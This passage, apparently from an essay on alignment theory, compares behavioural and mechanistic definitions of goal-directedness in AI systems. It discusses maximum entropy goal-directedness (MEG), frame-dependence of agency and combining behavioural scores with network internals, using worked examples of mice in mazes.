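That judgement is partly out of date. Researchers have since traced how a Sokoban network extends and abandons its routes, so analysing the internals of small networks now looks feasible. MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG only in a small grid, so both approaches have worked mainly on small systems. It is still much easier to write an exact definition in terms of behaviour, but the behavioural approach's advantage in computing the result for a given network is smaller than it was.

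It is also hard to compute anything about a system's complete behaviour. A circuit with 100 binary inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible input combinations, far too many to test. MEG avoids this by averaging over the situations that the system encounters, but we then learn little from the score about how the system behaves in other situations. To show that two circuits always give the same output, we would usually have to reason about their structure.

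Jenner suspects that any short proof that two circuits behave identically works by showing that they are structurally very similar. He guesses that this is often true of the circuits we meet in practice, but he wouldn't be surprised if any reasonable formal version were false. If he is right, someone who defines goal-directedness by behaviour may still have to study a network's mechanism to determine whether it is goal-directed.

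### The case for mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues also explain why a mechanistic approach might eventually work better. If we could reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, we might see which variables it pursues, and our conclusion might still hold when the situation changes.

A mouse that follows instructions shows how much the choice of variables matters. Suppose we tell it to go left or right, each half the time, and it always obeys. If we measure its goal-directedness towards its final position alone, it scores 0, because it ends up on each side half the time, as a random mouse would. If the utility function can also depend on the instruction, the mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues argue that, in general, we can fully capture the goal-directedness of such agents only by including the instruction. We can guess that in this example, but with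 an unfamiliar network we might have to look inside to find out which variables to include.

Examining the CoinRun agent's network might also have revealed its target before anyone thought to move the coin. But a network represents many things it doesn't pursue, such as walls. To identify the goal among them, we need to know what makes a represented thing a goal, which is what a mechanistic definition was supposed to tell us. Better tools for examining networks would therefore help more with applying the definition than with writing it.

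### Minds and categories of behaviour

Adam Shimi originally argued for behavioural definitions on the grounds that we ask whether an AI is goal-directed because we want to predict whether it is safe and whether it can compete with other designs. Both depend only on what the AI does, so he concluded that goal-directedness should too.

A commenter replied that the same argument would fail for anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. The commenter expected a behavioural definition of anger to leave out a lot, since angry people may only imagine punching someone, and people who aren't angry can pretend to be.

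Shimi answered that if he only wanted to know whether someone would punch him, he would not need to distinguish real anger from a pretence that matched it in every possible situation. The commenter then argued that people are much better at reasoning about minds than at sorting behaviour into abstract categories, so goal-directedness should be easier to break into parts in cognitive terms.

The commenter may well be right about people, but reasoning well about something is different from formalising it. Shimi asked whether the commenter meant Dennett's intentional stance, which is how we usually reason about other people's minds. The commenter said no, and gave the example of AlphaGo, which searches through possible games, while its value network alone doesn't. That difference is easy to understand, but people still disagree about how to define search. The commenter also thought that formalising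 goal-directedness in humans was pretty hopeless, and saw little reason to expect neural networks to be much easier.

Shimi agreed that a complete formalisation was probably impossible. He hoped to formalise some of the components and get a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems but not others. For example, if one mouse plans further ahead and another adapts better to new mazes, neither might rank as more goal-directed than the other.

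Another commenter pointed out that even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness could be one of the causes of that behaviour, in which case we needn't define it by its effects. We worry about an infection because of its symptoms, for example, but define it by the germ that causes them. Shimi accepted this criticism but still wanted to assign the same goal-directedness to two systems with the same behaviour. The commenter who had brought up anger doubted that this would ever matter. Apart from an infinite lookup table, they couldn't see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically without basically the same cognition.

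### One notion at a time, or a general theory

Jenner advised tackling mechanistic definitions of search and goal-directedness directly, without first developing a theory of abstraction. He gave this advice even though he was developing such a theory himself and regarded definitions of this kind as a possible side benefit of his work.

Jenner also described the opposite hope, that one theory might provide "definitions for many concepts in one swoop", and credited Wentworth with roughly the same idea. One reason for optimism is that a general problem can be easier than a special case, since a framework that has to cover circuits and Turing machines as well as networks can be tested on more examples. Jenner also pointed out that people have turned other vague ideas, such as information, causality and symmetry, into useful mathematics. But he worried that abstractions of computations might be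 too messy for a good general theory. A commenter on his post expected most problems to have several solutions, each of which would generalise only a little.

So far, his advice has worked best for behavioural goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues built MEG from utility functions and entropy, without needing a theory of abstraction. It is less clear that we can define search without one. To claim that a network runs a breadth-first search, we have to explain when a description of an algorithm fits what happens in the network, which is what a theory of abstraction is meant to do. Without some limit on how we map activations to the parts of an algorithm, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network. A definition of search therefore needs such a limit, though it may not need a complete theory of abstraction.

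### Whether either kind can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that neither kind of definition can give an objective measure. Behavioural measures usually rest on the intentional stance, which allows several equally valid descriptions of a system, provided that each predicts well in its own context. On that view, they argue, a score shows only how well a particular model fits the system and doesn't measure a property of the system itself. Mechanistic approaches are closer to theories in which an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions, and they face the obstacles of multiple realisability and externalism.

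A related argument comes from Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argue that we can't check any of them without making a choice that the system doesn't make for us:

- The system has a boundary. We could count a stick as part of the person who uses it or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers.
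- It is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it. To test this in a causal model, we have to choose the model's variables.
- It has a goal. We could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a principle for deciding which goals count.
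- It adapts. The table mouse adapts if any change in its moves counts, since it goes a different way when the cheese is in a different corner. It doesn't adapt if we require its table to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that we can measure agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to future work.

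I find the dependence convincing, and we can see it in MEG. Imagine a mouse facing four doors, with cheese always behind the first. It chooses the first door half the time and the second door half the time. If the utility function can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the best prediction gives the first door a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The score is then

½ log(1/2) + ½ log(1/6) − log(1/4) = 0.14.

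If the utility function can depend on which door the mouse chooses, we can assign the same high value to the first two doors. The best prediction then gives each of them a probability of 1/2, and the score is log(1/2) − log(1/4) = 0.69. This is almost five times as high as before for the same mouse.

These two results are consistent with each other. The mouse is only weakly directed towards cheese and more strongly directed towards the first two doors. Speed works in a similar way. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. We can still measure speed, but we have to specify what it is relative to.

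Physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. The theory of goal-directedness has only a few results like these, such as the proof that changing the units of utility leaves a MEG score unchanged. We have no general rule for converting a score when we change the variables, and the doors example shows that the score can change a lot.

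Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong once we have a purpose. If we want to know whether a mouse will eat the cheese, a frame that includes cheese is better than one that includes only doors. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and leave this for further research. Whether a frame correctly predicts the mouse's next hundred moves doesn't depend on which frame people prefer.

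Letting people choose the variables is still risky, because someone who looks at the behaviour first could keep changing them until a system seemed goal-directed, or until it didn't. Stating the choice of variables before the test, and then trying it on new situations, would make this much harder.

I therefore don't think that depending on a frame defeats a definition, but whoever uses the definition has to state the frame and defend it. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, if researchers make the assumptions explicit and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They also write that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it, but that isn't true of every measure. In CliffWorld, for example, the policy that moved mostly at random had a MEG score close to zero.

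They would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and see how patterns such as persistence emerge, without first defining the agents' goals. This would be a good way to find unexpected behaviour. But an observer who records persistence has to decide what the agent is persisting in, so simulations don't remove the need for a frame.

Mechanistic definitions are also frame-dependent, because we have to choose the boundary of the system, the level at which we describe it, and how to translate its activations into goals and processes. Frame-dependence is a reason to be careful with both kinds of definition, but it doesn't favour either.

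### Definitions that use both

MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by applying MEG to a network's hidden states, the activations between its input and its output. Researchers would look for a utility function of these activations instead of one of the mouse's position. In the maze network, for example, the function could use the channels that track the cheese. The possible goals would then come from what the network represents, so researchers wouldn't have to guess all the relevant variables.

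Defining utility functions over hidden states doesn't by itself narrow down the possible goals. If a network's activations preserve all the information about its situation, we can rewrite any utility function of the situation as a function of the activations, so the highest possible score would be at least as high as before, however complicated the rewritten function was. To learn something from the activations, we have to limit which functions of them we allow, perhaps to weighted sums, so that the network must represent the goal in a simple form. We would also need to be careful with networks that remember their past moves, because a utility function could then reward the moves themselves.

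With such a limit, MEG would no longer be a purely behavioural measure. Two networks that behaved identically could get different scores if they represented the same situations differently. We would have an exact formula for a partly mechanistic definition, but we would still have to show that the limit was sensible.

Arghal and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a network's internals, so a researcher using their approach has to decide what to conclude when the two conflict. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes criteria and interventions for distinguishing systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Its single framework is meant to cover simple physical systems, living organisms and current AI.

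By a criterion like this, the planning mouse has a goal, while the mouse with the complete table presumably only appears to have one. Someone who thinks the two mice are equally goal-directed because they always make the same moves would reject the criterion, however precisely we wrote it.
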